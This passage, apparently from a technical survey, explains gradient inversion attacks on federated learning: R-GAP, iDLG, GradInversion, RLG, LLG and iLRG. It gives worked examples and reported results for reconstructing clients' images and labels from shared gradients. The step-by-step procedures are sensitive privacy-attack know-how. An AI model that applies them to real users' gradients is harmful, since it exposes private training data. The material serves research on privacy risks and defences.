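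The B² shortfall is also only a partial explanation, because it treats the sensitivities as free unknowns. An attacker who knows the model can calculate them from any candidate inputs and labels. In the example with 50 inputs and a batch of four, the attacker then has 584 equations for finding 200 input values and the labels. The missing information is therefore often present elsewhere in the network, but using it means solving nonlinear equations again. *SPEAR* instead finds Q from the zeros that ReLU leaves in the sensitivities.

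### R-GAP: solving one layer at a time

If the attacker already knew a layer's outputs and sensitivities, finding the layer's input would be a linear problem. Zhu and Blaschko's attack, R-GAP (recursive gradient attack on privacy), uses this by starting at the last layer and working backwards. For one image and a two-class network, it works as follows.

1. Multiply each weight in the last layer by its gradient and add up the products. The sum equals −μ/(1 + e^μ), which leaves at most two possible values of μ. The sign of the gradient gives the label.
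2. Calculate the output's sensitivity from μ and the label. Dividing the last layer's gradient by it gives that layer's input.
3. Move back one layer. Reverse the activation function to get this layer's outputs z from the input just recovered, and use the known weights to pass the sensitivities back.
4. Solve for this layer's input x using two sets of linear equations. The weight constraints, Wx = z, supply one equation per output. The gradient constraints, Kx = ∇W, supply one per weight, where K is a matrix built from the sensitivities.
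5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until x is the image.

The weight constraints make this work for convolutions. A convolution applies the same few weights at every position and adds up their gradients, so its gradient has few entries. Six 3 × 3 filters on a colour image have 162 weights, far fewer than the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image. But the filters produce 5,400 outputs, each of which can supply a weight constraint, and this more than makes up the difference. A ReLU output of zero supplies no weight constraint, because any negative input could have produced it. Zhu and Blaschko therefore mostly used Leaky ReLU, which can be inverted.

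On a randomly initialised six-layer network and CIFAR-10 images, R-GAP had a mean squared error of 0.010, compared with 0.050 for DLG, which was given the correct labels. R-GAP also ran orders of magnitude faster. Cutting one layer to 20 channels left that layer with too few linear equations. R-GAP's error then rose to 1.4, while DLG's barely changed, at 0.053, so DLG was evidently using information that R-GAP missed.

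Zhu and Blaschko call this information virtual constraints. When a layer turns two numbers into three, the three outputs must lie on a two-dimensional surface, which restricts the next layer's input. Activation functions bend the surface, so R-GAP's linear equations can't include this restriction. Gradient matching satisfies it automatically because it runs the network forwards from an actual image.

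In LeNet, a small convolutional network, switching from sigmoid to Leaky ReLU activations lowered the first layer's condition number from about 18,000 to 1,200. The error of R-GAP, which carries errors from each layer to the one before, fell from 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, while DLG's error rose from 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.052. Zhu and Blaschko suggest that DLG has to find a more accurate match when the network is ill-conditioned. A simpler explanation is that Leaky ReLU, like ReLU, has a kink that makes optimization with L-BFGS harder. Changing the activation altered both the conditioning and the smoothness, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

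### Predicting which networks leak

Zhu and Blaschko used their equations to define an index that can be computed from the architecture alone. For each layer, the index is the number of input values minus the numbers of weight, gradient and virtual constraints. Full recovery is impossible if the index is positive, and possible if it is negative and the constraints are independent. The layer with the highest index determines the result for the whole network, because surplus equations in later layers can't replace information missing near the image.

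They tested the prediction on five small networks with CIFAR-10 images:

| Highest index of any layer | −484 | −208 | 316 | 405 | 405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.013 | 0.056 | 0.063 |

The errors follow the index closely, and some networks with more parameters leaked less. Zhu and Blaschko concluded that the architecture matters more than the number of parameters.

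Tests on a trained ResNet-18, whose skip connections add a block's input directly to its output, gave further support. According to the index, the skip connection around the third block was critical. Removing it nearly tripled the error of Geiping and colleagues' attack, whereas removing the one around the eighth block made little difference. Neither removal reduced the network's accuracy.

The index did poorly on the much deeper ResNet-101. Its value was about −14,000, which implies full recovery, but the attack's mean squared error was 0.96. Removing a single skip connection raised the error to 1.3 or 1.8, depending on the connection, without changing the index. These results support Zhu and Blaschko's description of the index as an upper bound on the risk. A positive value is evidence of some protection, but an attack can still fail when the value is negative.

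Chen and Campbell (2022), in *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching*, started from the same layer-by-layer equations. They identified three sources of error in R-GAP: mistakes carried over from later layers, ill-conditioning, and the choice of solution when a layer has too few equations. When there are too few equations, many inputs satisfy them, and R-GAP picks the one with the smallest norm, which may not be the real input. Their hybrid attack uses gradient matching to choose a better solution.

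They also measured security by the rank of each layer's equations, which counts only the independent ones, instead of by the total number. One of their networks begins with six 4 × 4 filters that move two pixels at a time. This layer has 1,350 outputs and 288 weights, which give 1,638 equations for 3,072 pixel values, but the rank is only 1,602. The 36 redundant equations correspond to the 6 × 6 pairings of the layer's channels. For each pairing, multiplying the first channel's gradient equations by the second channel's known filter weights and adding the results gives a sum that the outputs already determine.

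For a network with D convolutional layers, where layer i has $n_i$ input values and its equations have rank $r_i$, the metric is

$$c = \sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{D-i+1}{D}\,(r_i-n_i)$$

A value of zero means that no layer is short of equations, and a more negative value should mean a safer network. Shortages in layers closer to the input image are weighted more heavily. The network above, with one convolutional layer, scores 1,602 − 3,072 = −1,470.

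Chen and Campbell tested eight untrained networks, using two CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the mean squared errors:

| Metric c | Convolutional layers | Hybrid attack | Geiping and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0008 | 0.229 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.0020 | 0.230 |
| −1,470 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.326 |
| −1,995 | 2 | 0.0322 | 0.474 |
| −2,146 | 2 | 0.0417 | 0.508 |
| −2,266 | 2 | 0.0478 | 0.409 |
| −2,772 | 3 | 0.0610 | 0.426 |
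| −6,211 | 3 | 0.0139 | 0.218 |

For the hybrid attack, the metric ranks the first seven networks perfectly. It fails badly on the eighth, which it rates the safest by a wide margin. Geiping and colleagues' attack and DLG both had their lowest error on that network.

Virtual constraints probably explain the exception. The eighth network's first layer expands 3,072 pixel values into 12,544 features, and the metric counts all these features as independent unknowns at the second layer. Chen and Campbell left virtual constraints out of the metric because adding them to the attack had hardly improved its reconstructions. Zhu and Blaschko's index subtracts 9,472 virtual constraints at the second layer, which brings it to −192 there, and it stays negative throughout the network. It therefore classes the network as recoverable, which agrees better with the results.

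The metric also does not reflect how training affects the attack. After Chen and Campbell trained the network that scores −2,772, its score was unchanged, but the hybrid attack's error rose from 0.061 to 0.345. They acknowledge that rank shows whether a system has a unique solution but not how stable that solution is, and they suggest adding the condition number.

Neither analysis extends to batches. Zhu and Blaschko showed that R-GAP, given a batch, returns a weighted mixture of the images, and illustrated this with handwritten digits and a fully connected network. DLG separated a batch of two images, but with five it sometimes converged to a mixture much like R-GAP's. Chen and Campbell found no way to divide the averaged gradient constraints among the images without further assumptions.

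The difficulty begins at the last layer, where R-GAP starts. If that layer receives F features and has K outputs, one per class, its weight gradient has KF entries, while a batch of B images has BF unknown features. If B exceeds K, the gradient has fewer entries than there are unknown features, even before subtracting redundant entries.

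## Reading a label from the sign of the last layer's gradient

The last layer's gradient has too few entries to separate the features of a large batch, but labels are much easier to recover from it. Zhao and colleagues used this in iDLG (improved DLG). DLG searches for the image and its label together, while iDLG computes the label directly from the gradient, then keeps it fixed and searches only for the image.

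### One example

For a single example, only the true class has a negative logit gradient. If the last layer has biases, the attacker can read the label from the negative entry in the bias gradient.

If the last layer has no biases, the attacker can use its weight gradient, in which each class's row is that class's logit gradient times the same feature vector. ReLU and sigmoid never produce negative features, so with either one, only the true class's row is negative. Other activation functions can produce features of both signs, and then every row has both signs. The true class's row still points in the opposite direction to all the others, so iDLG picks the row whose dot product with every other row is zero or less.

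In the earlier three-class example, the logit gradient is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). If the features are (2, −1), the rows of the last layer's weight gradient are (1.4, −0.7), (−1.6, 0.8) and (0.2, −0.1). The second row has negative dot products with the first and third, −2.8 and −0.4, while those two have a positive dot product with each other, 0.35, so the correct class is the second.

Reading the label from the sign of the last layer's gradient works for any architecture, as long as the loss is cross-entropy and each example has exactly one correct class. According to *Enhancing Privacy against Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022), the sign does not give the label when the loss is squared error.

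Zhao and colleagues compared the two attacks on small convolutional networks (LeNets), with 1,000 random initialisations for each dataset and 300 iterations of L-BFGS per attack:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 10 | 100 | 5,749 |
| Correct labels, DLG | 89.9% | 83.3% | 79.1% |
| Correct labels, iDLG | 100% | 100% | 100% |

iDLG's perfect score follows from the algebra, so the experiment mainly measures how often DLG's search goes wrong. iDLG also recovered more images accurately, with the largest gain on the LFW faces.

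Wang and colleagues later found exceptions, with iDLG recovering 99.9% of labels on ImageNet and 95.6% on Flowers-17, a dataset of 17 kinds of flower. A randomly initialised network occasionally gives practically all its probability to one wrong class. Only two rows of the gradient are then non-zero, and they are exact opposites, so comparing their directions can't show which one belongs to the true class. A two-class model has this problem with every example. The attacker can still read the sign directly if a bias gradient is available or the features are known to be non-negative. Wang and colleagues report that even a few passes of training eliminate such extreme predictions.

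Batches are a more serious obstacle. Zhao and colleagues themselves point out that iDLG can identify labels only if the client shares a separate gradient for each example.

### What averaging does to the sign

After averaging, a class's entry in the bias gradient is negative only if the model's probabilities for that class sum over the batch to less than the number of examples of that class in the batch. For a class that occurs once, the sum must be below 1.

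Suppose the image in the three-class example, with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and correct class 2, shares a batch with an image from class 1. The model mistakes the new image for class 2 and gives it probabilities (0.05, 0.9, 0.05). The two probabilities for class 2 add up to 1.1, and the averaged logit gradient is (−0.125, 0.05, 0.075). Only the class 1 entry is negative, so the sign reveals class 1 but not class 2. *Breaking Secure Aggregation* (2024) also warns that the expected negative value may not appear when the gradient comes from a batch.

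A negative gradient entry proves that the corresponding class is in the batch, because an absent class receives only positive terms. A class in the batch can also have a positive entry, so checking the sign can miss some classes.

An untrained model gives each of the K classes a probability of roughly 1/K, which adds up to about B/K per class over a batch of B images. With 1,000 classes and 96 images, the total is about 0.1, far too small to cancel the −1 from a single occurrence. With ten classes and 32 images, it is about 3.2, so even a class that occurs three times can have a positive entry. *Enhancing Privacy against Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* therefore limits the method to cases with many more classes than examples.

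Training can make the sign less reliable. If an accurate model gives an image's true class a probability of 0.95, that image contributes only −0.05 before averaging. The other images cancel that contribution if their probabilities for the class add up to just 0.05.

### The minimum instead of the sum

In *See through Gradients*, Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021) found a way to recover more labels from an averaged gradient. This is the first stage of GradInversion, their attack that reconstructs batches of ImageNet photographs and uses the labels to guide its search. Labels also help newer attacks. Bouros and Liavas found that the quality of their subspace attacks fell much faster as batch size grew when the labels were unknown.

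For class i and feature m, the averaged weight gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{i,m}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\bigl(p_i^{(j)}-y_i^{(j)}\bigr)\,a_m^{(j)}$$

The simplest way to extend iDLG to a batch is to sum each class's row of the last layer's gradient over all the features and choose the B classes with the lowest sums. Yin and colleagues instead choose the B classes whose rows have the lowest minimum entries. A row with a negative sum must contain a negative entry, but a row with a positive sum can contain one too.

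The minimum works better than the sum because different images activate different features. Suppose a batch contains one cat image and one dog image, and the model assigns the "cat" class a probability of 0.6 on the cat image and 0.5 on the dog image. The logit gradients for "cat" are then −0.4 and 0.5. If the cat image's features are (0.1, 2.0) and the dog image's are (3.0, 0.2), the averaged gradient row for "cat" is (0.73, −0.35). The row's sum is positive, but its minimum is negative because the dog image barely activates the second feature, so we can still identify "cat" as a label in the batch.

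Yin and colleagues divided 10,000 randomly drawn images from the ImageNet training set into batches, with no label repeated within a batch. The percentages of labels recovered were:

| Batch size | 1 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100.0 | 95.89 | 89.88 | 84.51 | 80.53 |
| Minimum | 100.0 | 99.56 | 99.29 | 98.79 | 97.88 |

In a batch of 96 images, the sum gets about 19 labels wrong and the minimum about two. Accuracy was almost the same on ImageNet's validation set, which is separate from the training images, at 82.13% for the sum and 98.11% for the minimum. The leak therefore doesn't depend on the model having already trained on the images.

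### How often a label repeats

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes no label repeats, which they say generally holds when a random batch is much smaller than the number of classes. We can check this with the same calculation as for shared birthdays. If all K classes are equally likely, the second image avoids the first one's label with probability 1 − 1/K, the third avoids both earlier labels with probability 1 − 2/K, and so on. The probability that no label repeats is

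$$\prod_{k=0}^{B-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{K}\right)\approx e^{-B(B-1)/2K}$$

With 1,000 classes, the exact product gives:

| Batch size | 8 | 32 | 48 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of no repeated label | 97% | 61% | 32% | 13% | 0.9% |

The probability that no two images in a batch share a label falls quickly as the batch grows, because the number of pairs that could match grows roughly with the square of the batch size. A batch of 48 contains 1,128 pairs and a batch of 96 contains 4,560. The assumption that all labels differ is therefore reasonable for eight images but almost always false for 96, the largest batch in the test.

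A few repeated labels reduce recovery only slightly. The expected number of different labels in a batch of $B$ images drawn from $K$ classes is $K(1-(1-1/K)^B)$, which is 91.6 for 96 images and 1000 classes. GradInversion always returns 96 different classes for such a batch, so on average four or five of them would not be in the batch. Even a perfect ranking would then recover about 95% of the labels on average.

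The damage is much greater with fewer classes. With ten equally likely classes, only about one in 2,800 batches of ten has no repeated labels, and a batch of 11 always has at least one. Huang and colleagues showed that many images in large CIFAR-10 batches share a label. They point out that neither iDLG nor GradInversion can then determine how many images have a given label, or which ones.

Equally likely classes are also the best case for the attacker, because any imbalance makes repeated labels more common. Clients in federated learning often have unbalanced data. A phone whose owner mostly photographs one dog would have repeated labels in nearly every batch. *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (Zhu, Huang and Xie, 2024) describes later attacks that drop the assumption that no label repeats and estimate a count for each class.

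### RLG: looking for vectors with one negative entry

The minimum rule also requires non-negative features. *Revealing and Protecting Labels in Distributed Training* (Dang, Thakkar and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement with an attack called RLG, which uses the signs of the individual examples' logit gradients and works without knowledge of the features.

Each column of the last layer's weight gradient corresponds to one feature and is a weighted sum of the B vectors p − y, one for each example. Each vector has exactly one negative entry, at its example's true class. The attack tries to recover the individual vectors from these sums.

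1. Apply singular value decomposition to the gradient. This standard factorisation gives the gradient's rank and a set of independent vectors from which all its columns can be rebuilt. The rank normally equals the batch size.
2. For each class, use linear programming to check whether some combination of those vectors is negative at that class and zero or positive everywhere else.
3. Return the classes for which such a combination exists.

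For example, suppose a batch has two examples and the model has four classes. The logit gradients are (−0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) for the example from class 1 and (0.1, 0.2, −0.7, 0.4) for the one from class 3. The attacker has only two blends of these gradients, (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) and (−0.7, 0.1, 0.9, −0.3). Half the sum of the blends is (−0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), which is negative only at class 1. Half their difference is (0.1, 0.2, −0.7, 0.4), which is negative only at class 3. No combination is negative only at class 2 or only at class 4, so the attacker correctly recovers classes 1 and 3.

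With an exact gradient of full rank, every class in the batch passes this test, because p − y for an example of that class is one of the possible combinations. An absent class can also pass by coincidence. RLG's errors are therefore false positives, whereas the plain sign rule can only err by missing a class that is present.

RLG needs a batch smaller than both the number of classes, K, and the number of features. If there are too few features, the blends don't contain enough information to recover all the vectors. The number of classes matters because the entries of p − y always add up to zero. Once a batch has K − 1 independent examples, combinations of their vectors can produce every list of K numbers that adds up to zero. Some of those lists are negative only at class 1, others only at class 2, and so on, so every class passes the test and the attacker learns nothing from the result.

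Dang and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0 with batches of 10, 50 and 100 images. GradInversion's minimum rule failed on EfficientNet, whose swish activation function can produce negative features.

The output is a set of classes without counts, because two examples from the same class both have their negative gradient entry in the same place. If the rank is 50 but only 48 classes pass, the attacker also learns that there are at least two repeats, but not which classes they belong to.

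Dang and colleagues also applied RLG to speech recognition, where the classes were about 16,000 word pieces. The recovered labels reveal which word pieces occur in the speaker's transcript, but not their order.

### Soft labels

All these methods rely on the label being exactly 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Two common training techniques change these values. Label smoothing takes a share α of the label and spreads it evenly over all K classes. Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportions, so a training image might be 60% cat and 40% dog.

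With ten classes and label smoothing of α = 0.2, the true class has a label of 0.82 and each wrong class has 0.02. Suppose the model gives the true class a probability of 0.70, one wrong class 0.25 and the other eight 0.00625 each. The logit gradient is then −0.12 for the true class, 0.23 for the favoured wrong class and about −0.014 for each of the others. iDLG would choose the favoured wrong class because its gradient row is the only one pointing the opposite way from the rest. On an untrained model that gives every class 0.1, the true class would still have the only negative entry, so smoothing is more likely to make iDLG choose the wrong label after the model has had some training.

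Label smoothing gives little protection against attacks that don't use the sign. *MineGrad* (2026) recovers text from gradients shared during LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small matrices added to an existing model. The attack relies on a logit gradient that smoothing hardly changes, since it is 1 with hard labels and 1 − α/K with smoothed ones. On 100 samples from a question-answering dataset, the attack recovered all the tokens in 16-token passages, even at α = 0.4. For 32-token passages, raising α from 0.1 to 0.4 lowered the share of tokens recovered only from 78% to 76%.

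An attacker can also recover a soft label, which is easy for a single example if the last layer has biases. The attacker divides a weight gradient by its bias gradient to get the features, runs these through the last layer to get the predicted probabilities p, and subtracts the bias gradient p − y from p to get the label y.

Without biases, the attacker knows the features only up to a scale factor, as explained earlier. Wang and colleagues' attack searches for that factor, which for any non-zero row r of the weight gradient is $\lambda = 1/(p_r - y_r)$. Each guess at λ gives a candidate feature vector, which in turn gives candidate probabilities and a candidate label:

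$$\hat a = \lambda\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_r}, \qquad \hat y = \mathrm{softmax}(W\hat a) - \hat g$$

Here W is the last layer's weight matrix, and ĝ is the logit gradient implied by the guess, found by dividing each row of the weight gradient by â.

Wang and colleagues prove that the entries of ŷ add up to 1 for any λ, so checking the total doesn't narrow the range of valid labels. The attacker therefore has to know what kind of soft label the client used. The attack minimises the variance of all the entries except the largest for label smoothing, and of all except the two largest for mixup.

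On trained networks, this variance has many local minima where an ordinary optimiser can get stuck. Wang and colleagues try L-BFGS first. If it fails, they use particle swarm optimisation, which tests many values of λ at once and moves them towards the best ones found so far.

With mixup, the attack recovered 100% of labels on CIFAR-100, 97.6% on Flowers-17 and 100% on ImageNet, using 1,000 pairs of images from each dataset. The lowest accuracy in the main tests was 88.3%, for mixup on an untrained AlexNet, an older image classifier. Accuracy on the same network was 98.9% after training.

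They then measured how much the labels helped gradient matching to reconstruct mixup images. The table gives the average PSNR in decibels on CIFAR-10 with a LeNet:

| Distance and network | True soft label | Recovered soft label | Hard label from iDLG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, untrained | 28.27 | 28.24 | 10.70 |
| Squared distance, trained | 19.28 | 19.29 | 9.34 |
| Cosine distance, untrained | 25.76 | 25.81 | 23.01 |
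| Cosine distance, trained | 24.56 | 24.67 | 15.51 |

The recovered labels worked as well as the true ones. A hard label did much less harm with the cosine distance on an untrained network. In that setting, an attacker did not need to know the label beforehand, because searching for the label and image together, as DLG does, gave 26.45 decibels, slightly more than fixing the true label.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack only on single inputs. It doesn't extend directly to a batch. The rows of an averaged gradient are no longer multiples of one feature vector, so a single value of λ can't recover the features.

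## Counting labels when the batch is larger than the number of classes

A batch with more examples than the model has classes must contain repeated labels, so the attacker needs to know how many times each class occurs, not just which classes occur. The attacker can get these counts from the values of the logit gradients, but not from their signs alone.

### From a sign to a count

The averaged logit gradient $g_i$ is the mean predicted probability of class i, $\bar p_i$, minus the share of the batch that belongs to the class. An attacker can rearrange this to get the count:

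$$g_i = \bar p_i - \frac{n_i}{B}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n_i = B(\bar p_i - g_i)$$

The server can read $g_i$ from the last layer's bias gradient, and it usually knows B because it weights each client's update by the number of examples used to compute it. To count the labels, it still needs only $\bar p_i$.

Suppose an untrained model gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1. With a single example, the true class has a gradient of −0.9. With a batch of 100, the gradient for a class depends on its count as follows:

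| Examples of the class | 0 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged logit gradient | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 | −0.03 |

The sign rule detects the class with 13 examples but misses the classes with seven and ten. An attacker who knows that the mean prediction is 0.1 can still calculate the exact count for each class from its gradient value.

The number of unknown label counts doesn't grow with the batch size B. The K counts, one for each class, add up to B, which leaves K − 1 unknowns. The K gradient entries add up to zero, so they give K − 1 independent equations. Increasing a batch of CIFAR-10 images from 100 to 4,096 raises the number of unknown pixel values from 307,200 to about 12.6 million, while the number of unknown counts stays at nine.

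Exact label counts don't reveal which image has which label. If 100 images include ten from each of ten classes, there are about 10⁹² ways to assign the labels to the images. To pair labels with inputs, an attacker has to separate the examples, as Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi do when they recover inputs one by one.

### How precise the estimate must be

The attacker needs a more precise estimate of $\bar p_i$ when the batch is larger. One example changes $n_i/B$ by 1/B, so rounding gives the right count only if the estimate is within 1/(2B) of the true value. This tolerance is 0.005 for a batch of 100 and about 0.00012 for a batch of 4,096.

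Whether an attacker can count the labels exactly depends on how much the model's predictions vary from image to image. Suppose the attacker knows the long-run average prediction for class i, and individual predictions have a standard deviation of σ around it. The mean over B images typically differs from the long-run average by σ/√B, which becomes an error of about σ√B in the count after multiplying by B. Keeping that error below one half requires σ to be under 0.05 for a batch of 100 and under 0.008 for a batch of 4,096. An untrained network tends to give nearly the same probabilities to every image, so it may meet even the stricter limit, but a trained network's predictions vary far more.

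However, the error grows more slowly than the batch. If σ is 0.1, the count is typically off by one in a batch of 100 and by about six in a batch of 4,096. Larger batches therefore make exact counts harder to recover, but the share of labels the attacker gets wrong tends to fall.

### LLG: estimating the effect of one more example

LLG (label leakage from gradients), the attack by Wainakh and colleagues, uses the last layer's weights instead of its biases. It adds up the entries in each class's row of the weight gradient. If A is the typical sum of an example's features, the total for class i is roughly $A g_i$, or

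$$G_i \approx m\,n_i + s_i, \qquad m = -\frac{A}{B}, \qquad s_i = A\,\bar p_i$$

Wainakh and colleagues call m the impact. Each additional example of a class changes that class's total by m, which is the same for every class. The offset $s_i$ comes from the model's predictions and differs between classes. In 1,000 trials on an untrained network, with batches of 2 to 128 handwritten digits, 18% of the totals for classes in the batch were positive. After the researchers subtracted their estimated offsets, the correlation between totals and counts had an absolute value above 0.99.

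They considered attackers with three levels of knowledge:

- An attacker who sees only the gradient adds up the negative totals, divides by B and multiplies by 1 + 1/K to estimate the impact. This attacker can't estimate the offsets and sets them to zero.
- An attacker who also has the model runs dummy images through it, such as black squares or random pixels. Batches labelled entirely as class i give the impact, and batches labelled as other classes give the offset for class i.
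- An attacker with auxiliary data does the same with real images of the same classes.

Wainakh and colleagues found the factor 1 + 1/K by experiment, but a simple case explains it. If every example belongs to the same class and the model is untrained, the mean prediction of 1/K cancels that fraction of the signal, leaving 1 − 1/K. Multiplying by 1 + 1/K restores almost all of the signal (99% with ten classes).

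The attack then extracts the labels:

1. For every class with a negative total, record one label and subtract the impact from the total. Since the impact is negative, this moves the total up.
2. Subtract the offsets.
3. Record one label for the class with the lowest total, subtract the impact from that total, and repeat until there are B labels.

For example, suppose a batch of eight has 5, 2, 1 and 0 examples of four classes, the model gives every class a probability of 0.25, and each example's features add up to 8. The gradient totals for the classes are −3, 0, 1 and 2. The true impact of each label is −1 and every offset is 2, so subtracting the offsets gives the negated counts, −5, −2, −1 and 0. An attacker with only the gradient estimates the impact as −3/8 × 1.25, or about −0.47. Recording a label then changes that class's total by too little, so the attack keeps choosing the first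 class. It returns counts of 7, 1, 0 and 0, with six of the eight labels correct.

Wainakh and colleagues tested LLG on untrained networks with batches of 1 to 128, using digits, house numbers, CIFAR-100 and celebrity portraits labelled with five hair colours. They made the batches uneven, taking half the examples from one class and a quarter from another. The attacks without auxiliary data recovered between 77% and 100% of labels. With auxiliary data, accuracy stayed above 98%, though it fell somewhat in a separate test on digits with ResNet-20, a deeper network.

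The attacker with only the gradient did best on CIFAR-100, with over 96% accuracy, and worst on hair colour. Ignoring the offset causes little error when there are 100 classes, because the average prediction for each is only about 0.01. Accuracy fell as batches grew but levelled off between batch sizes of 64 and 128, which are well above the number of classes in three of the four datasets. LLG took 54 seconds to run the digit experiments with only the gradient and about 15 minutes with auxiliary data, compared with more than 17 hours for DLG.

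### Counts from dummy data

Geng, Mou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards General Deep Leakage in Federated Learning*, rearranged the same relationship to calculate each count directly:

$$n_i \approx \sum_{j=1}^{B} p_i^{(j)} - \frac{B\,G_i}{A}$$

The method estimates both the predictions and A by running dummy data through the network, so the attacker needs no real images. Like LLG, it assumes non-negative features, but it also assumes that each example's features add up to roughly the same number.

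The comparison with GradInversion's minimum rule used batches of 16 ImageNet images in which one label occurred up to nine times. With nine copies, the minimum rule recovered 49% of the labels. The number of copies had little effect on how many labels the new method recovered. In another test, where every label occurred twice, it recovered 99.0% of labels in batches of four and 96.4% in batches of 256.

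These ImageNet results are more trustworthy than the CIFAR-10 ones. For batches where each label appears four times, the paper prints the same seven accuracies for both datasets, which is probably a copying error. It also describes a batch of 256 as containing 64 different labels, which is impossible with CIFAR-10's ten classes. The ImageNet batches had fewer images than the dataset has classes, so Geng and colleagues' experiments are good evidence about repeated labels but weak evidence about batches larger than K.

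They also measured how a wrong count affects image reconstruction. In a batch of 16 with one repeated label, the minimum rule gets one label wrong. Average PSNR was 10.6 decibels with its labels and 19.1 with the new method's. Even with correct counts, images with the same label came out partly fused, with the outlines of one visible in another. When every label occurred four times, PSNR fell to 12.2 decibels.

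### iLRG: a system of linear equations

So far, the attacker has estimated the mean prediction separately from the counts. But a batch with many cats will usually have a higher mean prediction for "cat", so the two depend on each other. The iLRG attack, introduced by Ma, Sun and colleagues in *Instance-wise Batch Label Restoration via Gradients in Federated Learning* (2023), solves for all the counts together.

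Let $P_{c,i}$ be the average probability that the model gives class i on the batch's examples of class c. The sum of the predictions for class i is then $\sum_c n_c P_{c,i}$, and

$$\sum_{c=1}^{K} n_c P_{c,i} - n_i = B\,g_i \qquad \text{for each class } i$$

In *Unveiling the Shadows*, Zhang (2025) writes this system as Ay = ∇b, where y holds the unknown label counts and ∇b is the bias gradient. Each entry of A is a predicted probability, minus 1 where the class matches the label.

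For example, suppose a three-class model gives these average probabilities, and a batch of ten has 5, 3 and 2 examples of the three classes:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction on class 1 examples | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Prediction on class 2 examples | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Prediction on class 3 examples | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Sum of predictions over the batch | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
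| Count | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Averaged logit gradient | −0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The sign rule finds only class 1. The equations for the first two classes are −0.4n₁ + 0.2n₂ + 0.1n₃ = −1.2 and 0.3n₁ − 0.3n₂ + 0.1n₃ = 0.8. The third equation is redundant because the three always sum to zero, but the attacker also knows that the counts add up to ten. The only solution is n₁ = 5, n₂ = 3 and n₃ = 2.

In a real attack, the probabilities are estimates, so the equations may have no exact solution. Ma and colleagues therefore use the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse that gives a least-squares fit. They get the probabilities without outside data by estimating each class's average features from the last layer's gradient, then passing those features through the last layer.

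Ma and colleagues tested iLRG on three image datasets and four types of network. In most cases it identified over 99% of the classes present and recovered over 96% of the counts correctly. They report that recovery remained feasible with a batch of 4,096, and with activations such as Leaky ReLU and swish, whose outputs can be negative. Using the recovered labels also raised the PSNR of reconstructed images by 6 to 7 decibels on MNIST and CIFAR-100.

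Most research on label counting has used image classifiers. *EC-LDA* (2025) extends label counting to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as the members of a social network.

### Guessing equal counts

High accuracy on a large batch can be less impressive than it sounds. If every class is equally likely, an attacker can ignore the gradient and guess that each class occurs B/K times. The average share of labels this gets right is:

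| Batch size | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88% | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 88% | 63% |
| 4,096 | 98% | 94% | 80% |

With ten balanced classes and a batch of 4,096, an attack that recovers 96% of labels does worse than guessing that every class appears equally often. The same accuracy with 1,000 classes would be a substantial leak. The gradient is also more useful when the data are uneven. In Wainakh and colleagues' large, uneven batches with ten classes, guessing equal counts gets only about 40% of labels right, so their 98% accuracy reflects information in the gradient.

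### Trained models

Training makes counting harder because accurate predictions shrink the gradient. In his thesis, Zhang simplifies the problem to two averages per class, which the attacker estimates from auxiliary data. One, $p^+$, is the mean probability that the model gives the class on examples that belong to it, and the other, $p^-$, is the mean on examples that don't. Substituting these into the averaged gradient gives

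$$n_i = \frac{B\,(p_i^- - g_i)}{1 - p_i^+ + p_i^-}$$

Suppose a batch of ten has six examples of class 1 and four of class 2. An untrained model gives both classes a probability of 0.5 on every example, so $g_1$ is −0.1 and the formula returns 6. If the attacker estimates $p^+$ as 0.52, the formula returns 6.1, which still rounds to 6. If a trained model instead gives the correct class 0.95 and the wrong one 0.05, $g_1$ shrinks to −0.01, and the same error of 0.02 in $p^+$ changes the answer from 6 to 7.5. Small errors in the estimates matter much more for the trained model because the denominator has fallen from 1 to 0.1.

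Zhang also derives the logit gradient for focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that gives less weight to examples the model already classifies well. This gradient has the same p − y term, multiplied by a factor that depends on the predictions, so switching to focal loss doesn't remove the leak.

Wainakh and colleagues tested their attack, LLG, throughout training on handwritten digits, with batches of eight. When the model reached about 93% accuracy, LLG still recovered more than 60% of labels, whether it used only the gradient or auxiliary data as well. Guessing that each class appeared equally often recovered about 32%.

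Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AFGI*, attacked a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. Their method first records every class with a negative total. If labels are still missing, it feeds the totals through the network's final layers and treats unusually strong outputs as signs of repeated labels. They measured these accuracies:

| Batch size | 1 | 2 | 8 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
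| iDLG | 100% | 78.5% | 58.1% | 48.9% | 46.1% |
| GradInversion's minimum rule | 100% | 87.2% | 75.3% | 68.9% | 66.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | 100% | 98.9% | 87.0% | 81.0% | 79.2% |

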